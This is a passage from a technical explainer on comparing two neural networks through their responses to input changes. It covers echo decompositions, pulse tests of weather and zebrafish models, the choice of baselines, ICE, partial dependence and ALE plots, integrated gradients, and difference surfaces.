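2. Replace every ReLU that is on with a multiplication by 1, and every other ReLU with a multiplication by 0. Each layer is now an ordinary matrix, apart from its biases.
3. Set the biases to zero and send in a unit impulse, which is 1 at one pixel and 0 everywhere else. The output is one column of S(x).
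4. Send the biases through the fixed layers separately to get b(x).

Wang and colleagues call the columns source echoes, because each one shows where the value of one input pixel ends up. The rows are drain echoes, and each one shows where the value of one output pixel came from. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 of each, so the full matrix has over a million entries, but anyone interested in a few input pixels can calculate just the columns for those pixels.

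The two small networks have no biases, so their echoes are easy to work out. At (1, −0.5), the first unit in f is on and the second is off, so S is (1, 0) and the output is 1. The single unit in g receives 0.5 and is on, so S is (1, 1) and the output is 0.5. The echo of x2 is therefore 0 in f and 1 in g. At (1, 1), all the units are on and S is (1, 1) in both networks, so their echoes are the same.

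Wang and colleagues tried the method on DnCNN, a network that removes noise from images, and compared it with a bilateral filter, a classical method that replaces each pixel with a weighted average, giving more weight to pixels that are nearby and have similar brightness. The test image was 32 by 32 pixels, with brightness measured from 0 to 255, and had only two brightness values before noise was added. The network's mean squared error was 2.08, and the bilateral filter's was 15.46. The typical error in a pixel's brightness was therefore about 1.4 for the network and 3.9 for the filter, compared with 15 in the noisy image.

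The echo helps explain the result. In both methods, a pixel mainly influences others of similar brightness, even those in a separate part of the image. The network's echo appears to follow brightness more strictly than the filter's. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network has learned the same two principles that people built into the bilateral filter, and suggest improving the filter by changing how it weights brightness.

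Wang and colleagues present this experiment as a proof of concept, and it covers only one echo location in one very simple image. They also trained the network on two-level images like this one, while the bilateral filter had only two adjustable settings, so the error figures are weak evidence of how the methods compare on photographs. But the experiment does show how echoes can be used to compare what two methods do with a pixel, and the same comparison would work for two networks.

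### Why an echo is not the response to a finite pulse

An echo calculation passes a unit impulse through switches set by the original input. In a paired run, the network processes the pulsed input from the beginning, so the pulse can change the switches. At (−0.5, 0), the unit in g is off, so S is (0, 0) and the echo of x1 is 0. But adding 1 to x1 in a paired run turns the unit on and gives a response of 0.5.

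For a ReLU network, an echo is the local slope, which is the response to a tiny pulse divided by the pulse's size. It exactly predicts the response to a larger pulse as long as no unit switches on or off along the way. In g at (−0.5, 0), the prediction is exact for any pulse up to 0.5. In a network with many thousands of units, even a modest pulse will probably switch some of them.

With layers that are not piecewise linear, there can be more than one way to write the matrix. For example, x² can be written as x times x, with the first x held fixed as the multiplier. At x = 3, this gives a multiplier of 3 and no offset. The slope of x² there is 6, which gives the same output of 9 with an offset of −9. Only the slope predicts the effect of a small change. Wang and colleagues extend their framework to transformers, the architecture behind language models, by treating attention as a matrix of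 weights that the input determines. Holding those weights fixed leaves out the pulse's effect on them, so the result generally differs from the slope. The echoes of two networks are comparable only if both matrices are written using the same rule.

Calculating an echo this way also requires access to the network's internals, although one can estimate the slope from the outputs alone by using very small pulses. Measuring the finite response doesn't require that access. Unlike the slope, the finite response shows what happens when the input changes by an amount that could occur in practice.

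### Pulses in a simulated zebrafish

A network that forecasts well can still get the response to a pulse wrong. Cabanilla and Go trained a network on a chaotic two-variable system, in which small errors grow quickly. They used a simulated system because nobody can observe what real history would have been without a shock. The network forecast the system better than a linear model did, but neither model predicted the paths that followed a shock.

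Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski ran a larger test of this kind in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026). Their data came from a simulated zebrafish larva that sees moving stripes and swims in response. The simulation contains 36 neural units, all with known equations. Eight units in an early visual area feed 24 units in a later one, which feed four command units that control swimming.

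A language model wrote and revised programs that predict the activity of the 36 units one millisecond at a time. In one search it could use any design, while in the other its instructions included the circuit's wiring diagram, which shows which connections exist but not their strength. Lueckmann and colleagues selected the model with the lowest prediction error from each search and tested both with pulses.

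Each test started with one unit fully active and the other 35 at zero, which gave 36 starting states. A 37th test started with every unit fully active. The researchers switched off the visual input and followed the activity for 256 steps, once with the fish at rest and once with it swimming. They then calculated the mean absolute difference from the true simulation. Activity runs from 0 to 1, and the best models had these errors:

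| Test | Free design | With wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test data | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| A new combination of moving stripes | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Pulses at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Pulses while swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Both models are almost perfect on the ordinary test data, and the difference between them is far too small to matter for forecasting. On the pulses, however, the freely designed model's average error is more than a quarter of the whole range. When all the units start fully active, its activity oscillates, while the true activity decays smoothly.

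The correct responses can be worked out from the simulation's equations. The 24 units in the later visual area have no memory, so a pulse in one of them should vanish after a single step. Units in the early area do have memory. Without visual input, they lose 1% of their activity per step when the fish is at rest and 0.2% when it is swimming. After 256 steps, about 8% of a pulse should remain if the fish is at rest and about 60% if it is swimming, so a model must learn how the decay depends on swimming to get both cases right.

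Lueckmann and colleagues found that the freely designed model relied on connections among the 24 later units that do not exist in the simulation. It had learned to predict these units' activity partly from their own recent activity, whereas the simulated circuit uses the signal from the early area. This shortcut works very well while familiar stripes keep moving across the fish's eyes, but it fails when a pulse causes the units' past activity to no longer match what the fish currently sees.

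Three details limit the comparison. The second model was given the wiring diagram along with the fact that the 24 later units do not depend on their own past, which is part of the correct answer. The best freely designed model was unusually poor on pulses, but the difference is still large across the 50 best models from each search, where the median pulse error at rest was 0.14 for free designs and 0.03 for those with the diagram. Finally, the score compares the model's activity with the true activity without subtracting a run that has no pulse, so a model that settles at the wrong resting level gets a high error even if its response to the pulse is right. Subtracting a control run would separate the two kinds of error.

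### Pulse tests of weather models

Meteorologists know how the atmosphere should respond in some standard cases, although nobody knows the exact equations for its response to every disturbance. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) used four of these cases to test Pangu-Weather, a neural network trained on reconstructed global weather from 1979 to 2017.

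They started from the average weather of a season. The network would change this average even without a disturbance, so they calculated the change over one step and subtracted it at every step. The control run therefore stays constant, and any change in the disturbed run is a response to the disturbance.

The first experiment applied steady heating of 0.1 degrees per day to the tropical atmosphere, rather than a single pulse. The heating produced the wind pattern that theory predicts nearby, and waves that spread to higher latitudes over 20 days. The other three experiments changed only the initial state. A disturbance over the western North Pacific developed into realistic storms within days.

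The third experiment lowered the height of one pressure level and left the wind and everything else unchanged. Air should first flow towards the low, then turn because of the Earth's rotation until it blows around the low. In Pangu-Weather, the wind reached about 5 metres per second after one hour and 10 after three, and after six hours it blew nearly parallel to the lines of equal height. The low weakened from 100 metres below normal to 58 metres below. Hakim and Masanam consider this a particularly hard test because unbalanced initial states produce rapid oscillations that are difficult to resolve. They add that a physics-based model probably could not run it without modification.

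The fourth experiment placed low-pressure systems of different strengths over the tropical Atlantic. Those weaker than about 5 hectopascals did not intensify, while stronger ones rapidly grew into hurricanes. The response to a weak pulse therefore can't be used to predict the response to a strong one. Real hurricanes are also thought to need a strong enough initial disturbance, so the threshold is a sign of realistic behaviour. When the researchers removed all the water vapour, a strong initial low decayed, as it should.

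Hakim and Masanam found that the effects of each local disturbance spread outwards in a physically sensible way. They had expected each disturbance to affect the whole globe immediately, because nothing in the training prevents it. They did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model, so they could judge the responses only by their general pattern.

A year later, Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues made such a comparison in *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024), using two networks, GraphCast and SFNO, and a physics-based model from the US weather agency NOAA. They ran each model from 80 slightly different initial states, with and without a single added surface pressure observation from the North Pacific. Adding an observation this way also adjusts related quantities such as wind and temperature, so the pulse changed more than one number.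 They then averaged the differences between the paired runs after six hours.

In the physics-based model, a gravity wave spread outwards from the observation. SFNO produced only a weak wave and GraphCast produced none. Near the observation, the horizontal pattern was otherwise similar in all three models, but in both networks the effect was much stronger than in the physics-based model and reached too high into the atmosphere. Both networks were known for accurate forecasts, and their forecast scores did not show these differences. Slivinski and colleagues argue that the differences matter in practice, because forecasting centres use such responses to spread information from sparse observations to unmeasured places and quantities.

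More recent tests cover more networks, but many add random noise to the whole initial state. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) subtracts a clean run from a noisy one for six networks. With noise of one standard deviation, the difference settles at a constant level in Aurora, Pangu-Weather and SFNO, but at first grows exponentially in GraphCast. With ten times as much noise, SFNO's difference also grows rapidly, while Aurora's still settles. A test with only the weaker noise would have suggested that Aurora and SFNO respond in much the same way.

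The difference between two runs can settle even when the model's output is unrealistic. Pangu-Weather reduces the noise but ends up with physically unrealistic weather, whereas Aurora and SFNO return to realistic weather after the weaker noise. The experimenter therefore needs to look at both runs as well as the difference between them.

The shape of a disturbance matters as well as its size, so a network that damps random noise may still react strongly to a realistic pulse. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather strongly damps random disturbances in its first forecast step. The suggested explanation is that the network compresses the weather into a much smaller internal representation, which filters out patterns it can't predict. Hakim and Masanam's low-pressure systems grew in the same network, presumably because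 they resembled real weather.

Rounding errors can distort the response to a very small pulse. According to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), the rapid growth of tiny disturbances in several weather networks was numerical noise from graphics processors, and it shrank or vanished on ordinary processors. The researchers checked their own setup by running Pangu-Weather with a pulse of zero. The difference stayed at zero, as it should, but lower numerical precision made small disturbances grow noticeably more. This check takes one extra run, and any response smaller than the difference in that run is meaningless.

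Some of the newest comparisons between networks use lasting changes instead of pulses. In *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026), researchers repeatedly insert observed temperatures into four networks for 30 days and compare the results with runs without insertions. Aurora and Prithvi WxC respond most strongly and GraphCast most weakly. The version of GraphCast with 37 vertical levels develops a runaway feedback near the top of the atmosphere, which disappears when the researchers stop inserting temperatures at the highest levels. A single pulse might not have revealed this feedback, because each insertion adds to the effects of the previous ones.

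*AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI climate models, instead raises the sea surface temperature by 2 or 4 degrees and keeps it there for simulated decades. Physics-based models then warm more over land than over the sea. NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM reproduce this fairly closely, while ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen spread the warming more evenly and miss the extra warming over land. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) also finds broadly realistic responses to a warmer sea in NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with physical equations and was trained only on weather from 2001 to 2018. Such large and lasting warming lies well outside the training data, so a network that forecasts ordinary weather accurately can still respond to it unrealistically.

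## Choosing values for the inputs that stay fixed

The networks f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) and g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) have identical sweeps from the baseline (0, 0), but this depends on the baseline. With x2 fixed at −1, sweeping x1 gives

f(t, −1) = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−1) = ReLU(t)

g(t, −1) = ReLU(t − 1)

For negative t, both outputs are 0. For positive t, f rises immediately while g stays at 0 until t reaches 1, so f exceeds g by the smaller of t and 1. The same can happen with full-sized networks. In pulse tests of rainfall models, changing one fixed attribute of a river catchment changed two verdicts.

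Whether the gap between f and g matters depends on the data. Suppose x1 and x2 are readings from two thermometers on the same roof, measured as differences from the normal temperature, and the two readings have the same sign in every example. The networks agree when both readings are positive, and both return 0 when both readings are negative, so they agree on every example. The gap at x2 = −1 with x1 positive occurs at a combination of readings that never appears in the data. It would still matter if one thermometer could break and report −1 on a warm day.

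### Zero, the mean and the median

Zero is a good baseline if it means absence, such as no rain. But many training recipes standardise the inputs by subtracting each input's training mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Zero then represents the training mean. If daily rain has a mean of 3 millimetres and a standard deviation of 6, a dry day has an input value of −0.5, and an input of 0 means 3 millimetres of rain.

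Zero in the original units can also be a state that never occurs. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations with chaotic solutions. The state in which all three variables are zero is an unstable equilibrium that the system never reaches.

You can justify a zero baseline by checking that it produces a neutral output. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark with 14 networks that detect patterns in molecules, uses an all-zero input because none of the networks detects a pattern in it. This check is useful when comparing two networks because it takes one run of each and reveals any difference between their outputs at the baseline. But f and g both have neutral outputs at (0, 0), and their sweeps from that baseline are identical, so a neutral output doesn't make zero an informative baseline.

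Setting each fixed input to its mean may not produce a realistic case. Programmers often encode the time of day as two inputs, a sine and a cosine, so that every time is a point on a circle. If the data cover the day evenly, the mean is the centre of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any time. Binary inputs have a similar problem. If an input is 1 on working days and 0 on other days, and 70% of days are working days, its mean is 0.7. The network will still compute an output for that value, although it never occurred in training. It is better to run one sweep with the input at 0 and another with it at 1.

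The median is less sensitive to extremes than the mean, which helps with inputs such as rainfall, where a few storms can raise the mean far above the amount on an ordinary day. The median of a single input is usually equal or close to a value that occurs in the data, but the medians of several inputs may form an impossible combination. For example, if three binary inputs represent three equally common soil types, each input is 0 in two thirds of the examples, so the median of each is 0 and the baseline has no soil type.

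The fixed inputs can be set to an average of past data. *When the Fed Speaks* (Adamski and Ślepaczuk, 2026) does this with a recurrent network that forecasts the implied volatility of share options, which is the amount of future price movement that option prices imply. The network forecasts a surface of values for 41 strike prices and 21 times to expiry. An extra input is 1 on days when the US central bank announces its interest rate decision, −1 on the day after and 0 otherwise. To get an impulse response, Adamski and Ślepaczuk averaged the surfaces from before the announcements, ran the network from this average with the extra input at 1 and again at 0, and subtracted the second forecast from the first. For options expiring on the same day with a strike price near the current share index, the announcement raised forecast implied volatility by up to 20% on average.

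The averaged surface mixes calm and turbulent markets and may resemble neither. This hardly matters on the day of the announcement, because the network processes past surfaces and the announcement in separate branches and adds the results. Subtracting the two runs removes the contribution of the past surfaces, so the immediate response is roughly the same from any baseline. Keeping the branches separate also prevents the network from learning that an announcement has a stronger effect in nervous markets. On later days, the changed forecast goes back into the branch for past surfaces, which is nonlinear, so the response can then depend on the baseline.

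### A real example or a settled state

The fixed values can be taken from a real example, so their combination is known to have occurred. This assumes the example is representative, since an unusual patient or day can give an unusual curve. One compromise is to use the real example closest to the mean or median. Sweeping an input far from its original value can still produce combinations unlike any in the data.

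A recurrent network also needs a starting value for its internal state. Each network should start from the state it reaches after receiving the same input history as the other. A common choice is to hold the inputs constant until each network's state stops changing. Copying the state from one network to the other doesn't work, because a number stored in one network generally means something different in the other.

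Take the single unit from the section on pulses, whose state is

h_t = ReLU(0.8·h_{t−1} + x_t)

If a network multiplies its state by 0.8 at each step and then adds a constant input of 1, the state rises from 0 towards 5 and gets within 1% of it after 21 steps. With a factor of 0.99, the state would approach 100 and take 459 steps to get within 1%. A warm-up that is long enough for one network can therefore be too short for another. If it is too short, the comparison mixes the networks' responses to the pulse with their recovery from the starting state. Some networks never settle, or settle at different values depending on where they started.

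The state settles only if conditions stay constant for a long time, which may never happen. Suppose 10 units of rain fall every tenth day and none on other days. The average is 1 unit per day, and using that as a constant input again gives a settled state of 5. But with the real pattern, the state jumps to about 11.2 on each rainy day and falls to about 1.5 before the next one. Starting from several points in a real history better shows how the network normally responds.

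Inputs that arrive after the pulse also need values. *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models* points out that setting all later random shocks to zero gives a different path from averaging over them, and that setting them to zero is usually undesirable in a nonlinear model. Similarly, holding the fixed inputs in a sweep at their averages generally does not give the average output.

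### Many baselines at once

An experimenter can avoid choosing a single baseline by taking many from the data. Let e_1 to e_N be N real examples, and let F(t; e_i) be the network's output when the input under study is t and the others have the values they have in example e_i. Each example then has its own sweep, which statisticians call an individual conditional expectation curve, or ICE curve:

ICE_i(t) = F(t; e_i)

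Averaging these curves gives the partial dependence:

PD(t) = ( F(t; e_1) + F(t; e_2) + … + F(t; e_N) ) / N

Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. In f, setting x1 to 0.5 always contributes 0.5. ReLU(x2) is 0 half of the time and averages 0.5 the other half, which adds 0.25 and gives a partial dependence of 0.75. In g, the sum 0.5 + x2 is spread evenly between −0.5 and 1.5. It is positive three quarters of the time and averages 0.75 when it is, so the partial dependence is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. The table compares this with single baselines:

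| Value of x2 | f at x1 = 0.5 | g at x1 = 0.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average over all x2 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |

The averaged curves show a difference that does not appear with the mean baseline, but it is smaller than the difference at x2 = −1. The individual curves show the whole range of differences.

They also show whether the input under study interacts with others. *midr* (2025), which presents a software package for interpreting black-box models, describes a centred version of the plot that shifts every curve to 0 at a common reference point. With the reference point at x1 = 0, all the centred curves for f are ReLU(t), because x2 only adds a constant. The centred curves for g differ. For t between −1 and 1, the curve for x2 = 1 is a straight line with slope 1, while the curve for x2 = −1 is flat.

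*Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) notes that ICE plots don't show whether a function adds or multiplies its inputs, and that many overlapping curves are hard to read, which it calls the "spaghetti plot" problem. The curves also don't show which of the other inputs makes them fan out.

### Opposite effects that cancel

Partial dependence can be flat even if an input has a large effect. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) notes that this happens when the effect is positive for half of the data and negative for the other half. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* gives an example in which some curves are upward-opening parabolas and others are downward-opening, so their average is close to zero everywhere.

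Averaging can also hide differences between networks. Suppose one network computes x1·x2 and another computes −x1·x2, again with independent inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. Both have a partial dependence of 0 for every value of x1, so anyone comparing only the averages would conclude that the networks agree and that x1 has no effect. But at x1 = 1 their outputs differ by 2·|x2|, which averages 1 over x2.

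Plotting each network's ICE curves separately doesn't solve this, because both plots show the same fan of straight lines with slopes from −1 to 1. The experimenter has to subtract the two networks' curves for each example, take the absolute value of the difference, and then average over the examples. At x1 = 1, this gives the correct average gap of 1.

Regional effect plots deal with cancellation by averaging over parts of the data instead of all of it. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduces GADGET, a method that finds these parts automatically. It tries splitting the data at different values of the inputs, keeps the split that makes the curves within each part most alike, and splits the parts again if necessary. In the paper's bicycle rental example, the hour of the day has a different effect on working days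 than on other days, which a single average curve hides but separate curves for the two groups show.

For x1·x2, the natural split is at x2 = 0. The average slope is then 0.5 where x2 is positive and −0.5 where it is negative. The signs are reversed for −x1·x2, so the regional plots differ between the two networks. The slopes within each half still range from 0 to 1 in size. An experimenter should use the same regions for both networks, because otherwise their regional curves could differ only because they average over different examples. An experimenter could also apply GADGET to one network's output minus the other's, since this difference is a function of the same inputs.

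### What happens when inputs are correlated

Changing one input alone can create cases that never occur. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. A network still gives an output for such cases, but it has to extrapolate from what it learned in regions with data.

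Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested how networks behave outside their training data. The target was x1 plus a little noise. A second input, x2, had no effect on the target but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1, so the data lay in a band along the diagonal. They trained 100 networks with 20 hidden units each. The standard deviation between the networks' outputs was much larger in the corners away from the band, where one input is high and the other low. ICE curves followed the correct relationship reasonably well within the data but could be very different outside it.

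The extrapolation also distorted measures of how important each input is. One popular measure is how much the network's error grows when an input's values are shuffled among the examples. In a problem with ten inputs, Hooker and Mentch gave the first five equal effects and correlated only the first two. For neural networks and random forests, the measure wrongly ranked those two above the other three, and often above an input with a 20% larger effect. For linear regression, the ranking was correct. Hooker and Mentch also proved that the ICE and partial dependence curves of a linear regression have the right slope for the fitted model however the inputs are correlated. The distortion therefore requires both correlated inputs and a flexible model, such as a neural network.

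An experiment in Apley's *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) comes closest to comparing equally good networks. Apley used two inputs that were nearly equal in every example and an output of x1 + x2² plus noise. He generated 50 sets of 200 examples and trained a network with ten hidden units on each. In cross-validation, which tests a model on examples left out of training, such networks explained 96.5% to 97.5% of the variance, close to the theoretical limit of 97.2%. Yet their partial dependence curves varied so much that many were useless for finding the true effects.

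*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, concludes that ICE curves and partial dependence are most appropriate when the inputs are independent. This is sound advice for using a network to learn about the real system it models, but it is too strict for comparing two networks as functions, since they are different functions if their outputs differ at any input, even an impossible one. Correlation between inputs weakens the inference from that difference to a claim about real cases. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* interprets diverging partial dependence curves as a sign that the data leave the effect undetermined in that region. With correlated inputs, the undetermined region may be somewhere else, because the average at any one value of x1 includes values of x2 that cannot occur with it.

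### Accumulated local effects

One way to stay near the data is to average the network's output only over the examples in which x1 is already close to t. Apley calls the result a marginal plot. Its own flaw is that it can include the effects of other inputs that vary with x1. In the two-thermometer example, suppose that each reading is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and that the two always have the same sign but are otherwise unrelated. For positive t, x2 averages 0.5 and the marginal plot of f is t + 0.5. For negative t, the plot is 0. The plot therefore jumps by 0.5 at zero, although f has no jump, because x2 changes sign together with x1.

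Apley's solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages small changes in the output instead of the output itself:

1. Divide the range of the input into intervals with edges z_0, z_1, z_2 and so on, usually with equal numbers of examples in each.
2. For every example in interval k, run the network with the input at the upper edge z_k and again at the lower edge z_{k−1}, leaving the other inputs alone, and subtract.
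3. Average these differences over the examples in the interval. Call the result A_k.
4. Add up the averages from the first interval to the one that contains t, and subtract a constant c that makes the whole curve average zero over the data.

The formulas are

A_k = average of F(z_k; e_i) − F(z_{k−1}; e_i) over the examples in interval k

ALE(t) = A_1 + A_2 + … + A_k − c, where interval k contains t

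ALE keeps the other inputs at the same values in both halves of each subtraction, so their own effects cancel. It moves each example's swept input only to the edges of its interval, so the artificial inputs stay close to real ones if the intervals are narrow. With 50 grid points, ALE also needs only two runs per example, while partial dependence needs 50.

For the thermometers, with an interval edge at zero, f and g have the same ALE curve, ReLU(t) − 0.25. Whenever x1 is positive in the data, x2 is too, and raising x1 raises both outputs equally. Partial dependence ignores the link between the readings and still gives 0.75 and 0.5625 at x1 = 0.5. The entire 0.1875 gap comes from pairs of readings that never occur. Similarly, the ALE curves for Apley's 50 networks were all close to the true effects, but their partial dependence curves were erratic. If two networks' partial dependence curves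 differ but their ALE curves match, the networks probably differ outside the data.

The methods make different assumptions about correlated inputs. An ICE curve describes a real case only if that case could have kept its other values while the input changed. Partial dependence assumes that the other inputs have the same distribution whatever the value of the input under study, which is true if they are independent of it. ALE allows for correlation, but it joins local changes from different groups of examples, so the curve may not describe any single case.

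The function x1·x2 illustrates this last problem. For any fixed x2, its sweep is a straight line. But if the two inputs follow standard normal distributions with correlation ρ, Apley calculates that the ALE curve for x1 is the parabola ρ·(x1² − 1), while partial dependence is 0 everywhere. The parabola appears because x2 tends to have the same sign as x1. Apley argues that neither curve is clearly better and that with such a strong interaction, the effects of single inputs shouldn't be interpreted on their own. ALE has an advantage for comparing x1·x2 with −x1·x2 if ρ isn't zero, because the two parabolas open in opposite directions. If the inputs are independent, both ALE curves are flat.

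ALE is also less reliable for computing a single importance score. Borgonovo and colleagues built two scores from it and tested them on Hooker and Mentch's ten-input problem. One gave values and rankings far from the truth, and the other treated the two correlated inputs as uncorrelated. The scores were also sensitive to the choice of intervals. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that when inputs are highly correlated, importance measures that ignore the correlation often give drastically different results from those that account for it, and that both kinds have serious shortcomings.

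### Keeping the artificial inputs plausible

A simple precaution is to mark the plausible part of each sweep. Hooker and Mentch draw an ICE curve as a solid line where x1 is within two standard deviations of its expected value given the other inputs, and as a broken line elsewhere. If x1 and x2 follow standard normal distributions with a correlation of 0.9, x1 usually falls between −2 and 2, but for an example with x2 = 1 the plausible range is only about 0.03 to 1.77. If two networks' curves differ only in the broken sections, the difference involves inputs that rarely occur.

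Hooker and Mentch warn against averaging just the solid parts into a new partial dependence curve. Different examples would then contribute at different values of x1, so the curve could show the effect of x2 as if it belonged to x1, as a marginal plot does. Marking the range also requires estimating how the inputs depend on each other, which is difficult when there are many inputs.

Borgonovo and colleagues propose a way to generate plausible replacement values:

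1. Convert every input to a scale on which its values follow a bell curve, keeping their order.
2. Predict the input under study from the other inputs.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the examples and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results to the original units.

They prove that the new examples have the same distribution as the data if a Gaussian copula describes the inputs, meaning that the inputs jointly follow a multidimensional bell curve on the converted scale. Real data needn't meet this condition, and the thermometer data don't. The procedure would give about 6% of the examples readings of opposite sign, far fewer than the half that ordinary shuffling would.

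In a test on Boston house prices, the most accurate of three models was a linear regression that included products of pairs of inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues explained its prediction for a house with a value of 8.8 using a standard method that recombines inputs freely, and the model predicted −1000 for one combination. The importance score for one input was about 220 with ordinary shuffling but 0.72 with plausible replacements. A neural network on the same data was affected much less overall, although ordinary shuffling still inflated the scores of its two most important inputs. Extrapolation error therefore depends on the model, and a probe that uses impossible inputs can make two models look more different than they are in practice.

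### The debate over baselines in feature attribution

Researchers in explainable machine learning have debated baselines mainly in connection with integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It takes the difference between a network's outputs at an input x and at a baseline x′, and divides it among the individual inputs. The share of input i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × (the average slope ∂F/∂x_i along the straight line from x′ to x)

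The shares always add up to the whole difference in output, but the division depends on the baseline. Whether two networks look the same can therefore depend on the baseline too, as with sweeps. Take x = (1, 1), where f and g both give 2. From the baseline (0, 0), every slope along the line is 1, so the shares are 1 and 1 in both networks. From the baseline (0, −1), where both networks give 0, the shares in f are still 1 and 1. In g, the sum of the inputs rises from −1 to 2, so the ReLU is on for the last two thirds of the line and both average slopes are 2/3. Multiplying by the distances that x1 and x2 cover, 1 and 2, gives shares of 0.67 and 1.33.

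Zero is the usual baseline and has drawn the most criticism. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) says that an all-black baseline image often introduces artefacts or misses relevant inputs when it is far from the data. One reason is that integrated gradients multiplies each input's average gradient by x_i − x′_i, the input's difference from the baseline, so a black pixel gets zero attribution however much the network relies on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that the line from zero to a real input can also start outside the region the data occupy, where training hasn't constrained the network's slopes. The mean is often closer to the data but can still be very unlike a typical input.

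Sweeps avoid the first of these problems because they show the output itself, without multiplying it by a distance. An experimenter can therefore sweep a black pixel like any other. Sweeps also don't need a baseline that represents missing information, since they don't divide the output among the inputs. But a sweep can leave the data support as easily as the line in integrated gradients can.

The main reply to the critics has been to use many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) traces this idea to Sturmfels and colleagues, who argued that different baselines express different notions of what it means for an input to be missing. Expected gradients averages the shares over baselines drawn from the data, which makes the result more stable and less dependent on any one baseline. Partial dependence extends a single sweep in the same way, by averaging over the data, and both averages can hide opposite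 effects that cancel out.

Another option is to choose a baseline that suits the question. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) argues that in medicine, a black image or a row of zeros doesn't represent the absence of disease. It proposes using a counterfactual baseline, which is the same patient's data without the disease's effects. With a perfect counterfactual, only the measurements that the disease changed receive any attribution. This follows almost directly from the formula, because the other measurements equal their baseline values. Real counterfactuals come from generative models and are imperfect. In the paper's tests, explanation quality fell gradually as the baseline moved from the ideal counterfactual through generated ones towards zeros.

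Higgs and colleagues make a similar point about weather and climate, where no state of the atmosphere counts as "nothing". They suggest using the average for the time of year, a reference forecast or another member of a set of forecasts as the baseline, depending on the purpose of the explanation. These would also work for sweeps. For example, to learn why two networks disagree about tomorrow's storm, an experimenter could start from the normal weather for that date and change one input at a time to its current value.

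## Mapping the difference between two networks over a pair of inputs

Sweeps from the baseline (0, 0) cannot distinguish f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) from g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2), because these networks differ only where both inputs have moved away from zero. Varying two inputs at once reveals the difference. For any two networks f and g that take the same inputs, the difference is itself a function,

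D(x) = f(x) − g(x)

and a difference surface shows D over a grid of two inputs. Drawing one takes five steps:

1. Choose a baseline and two inputs to vary.
2. Choose a range for each of the two inputs and place m grid points along it, which gives m × m combinations.
3. For each combination, put the two values into the baseline and leave the other inputs alone.
4. Run both networks on the result and subtract g's output from f's.
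5. Plot the differences as colours or heights.

For the two small networks, five grid points per input give these differences:

| | x1 = −1 | x1 = −0.5 | x1 = 0 | x1 = 0.5 | x1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 = −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2 = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The two sweeps from (0, 0) are the middle row and the middle column, which contain only zeros. D is also zero where the inputs have the same sign, and it is the smaller of |x1| and |x2| where the signs differ. For example, if x1 is positive and x2 is negative, f outputs x1, while g outputs the larger of x1 − |x2| and 0.

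Plotting f and g side by side is less reliable than plotting their difference. Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018), in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*, note that most papers explain each model separately and then display the results together, which can make the differences hard to see. If two surfaces both range from 0 to 100, a gap of 0.5 between them is too small to notice.

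### Making the outputs comparable

Subtracting one output from the other makes sense only if both networks output the same quantity in the same units. Suppose f predicts rainfall in millimetres and g predicts standardised rainfall, with a training mean of 3 millimetres and a standard deviation of 6 millimetres. An output of 0.5 from g then means 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6 millimetres. Without this conversion, the surface would mostly show the difference in units.

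Each network also has its own preprocessing, so the same scaled value can represent different inputs. Suppose the training temperatures had a mean of 10 degrees and a standard deviation of 8 for f, but a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 5 for g. A temperature of 20 degrees is then 1.25 for f and 1.6 for g. Sending 1.25 to both would compare f at 20 degrees with g at 18.25. It is safer to define the grid in the original units and convert it with each network's own preprocessing. For images, the pixel range, colour channel order and cropping can also differ.

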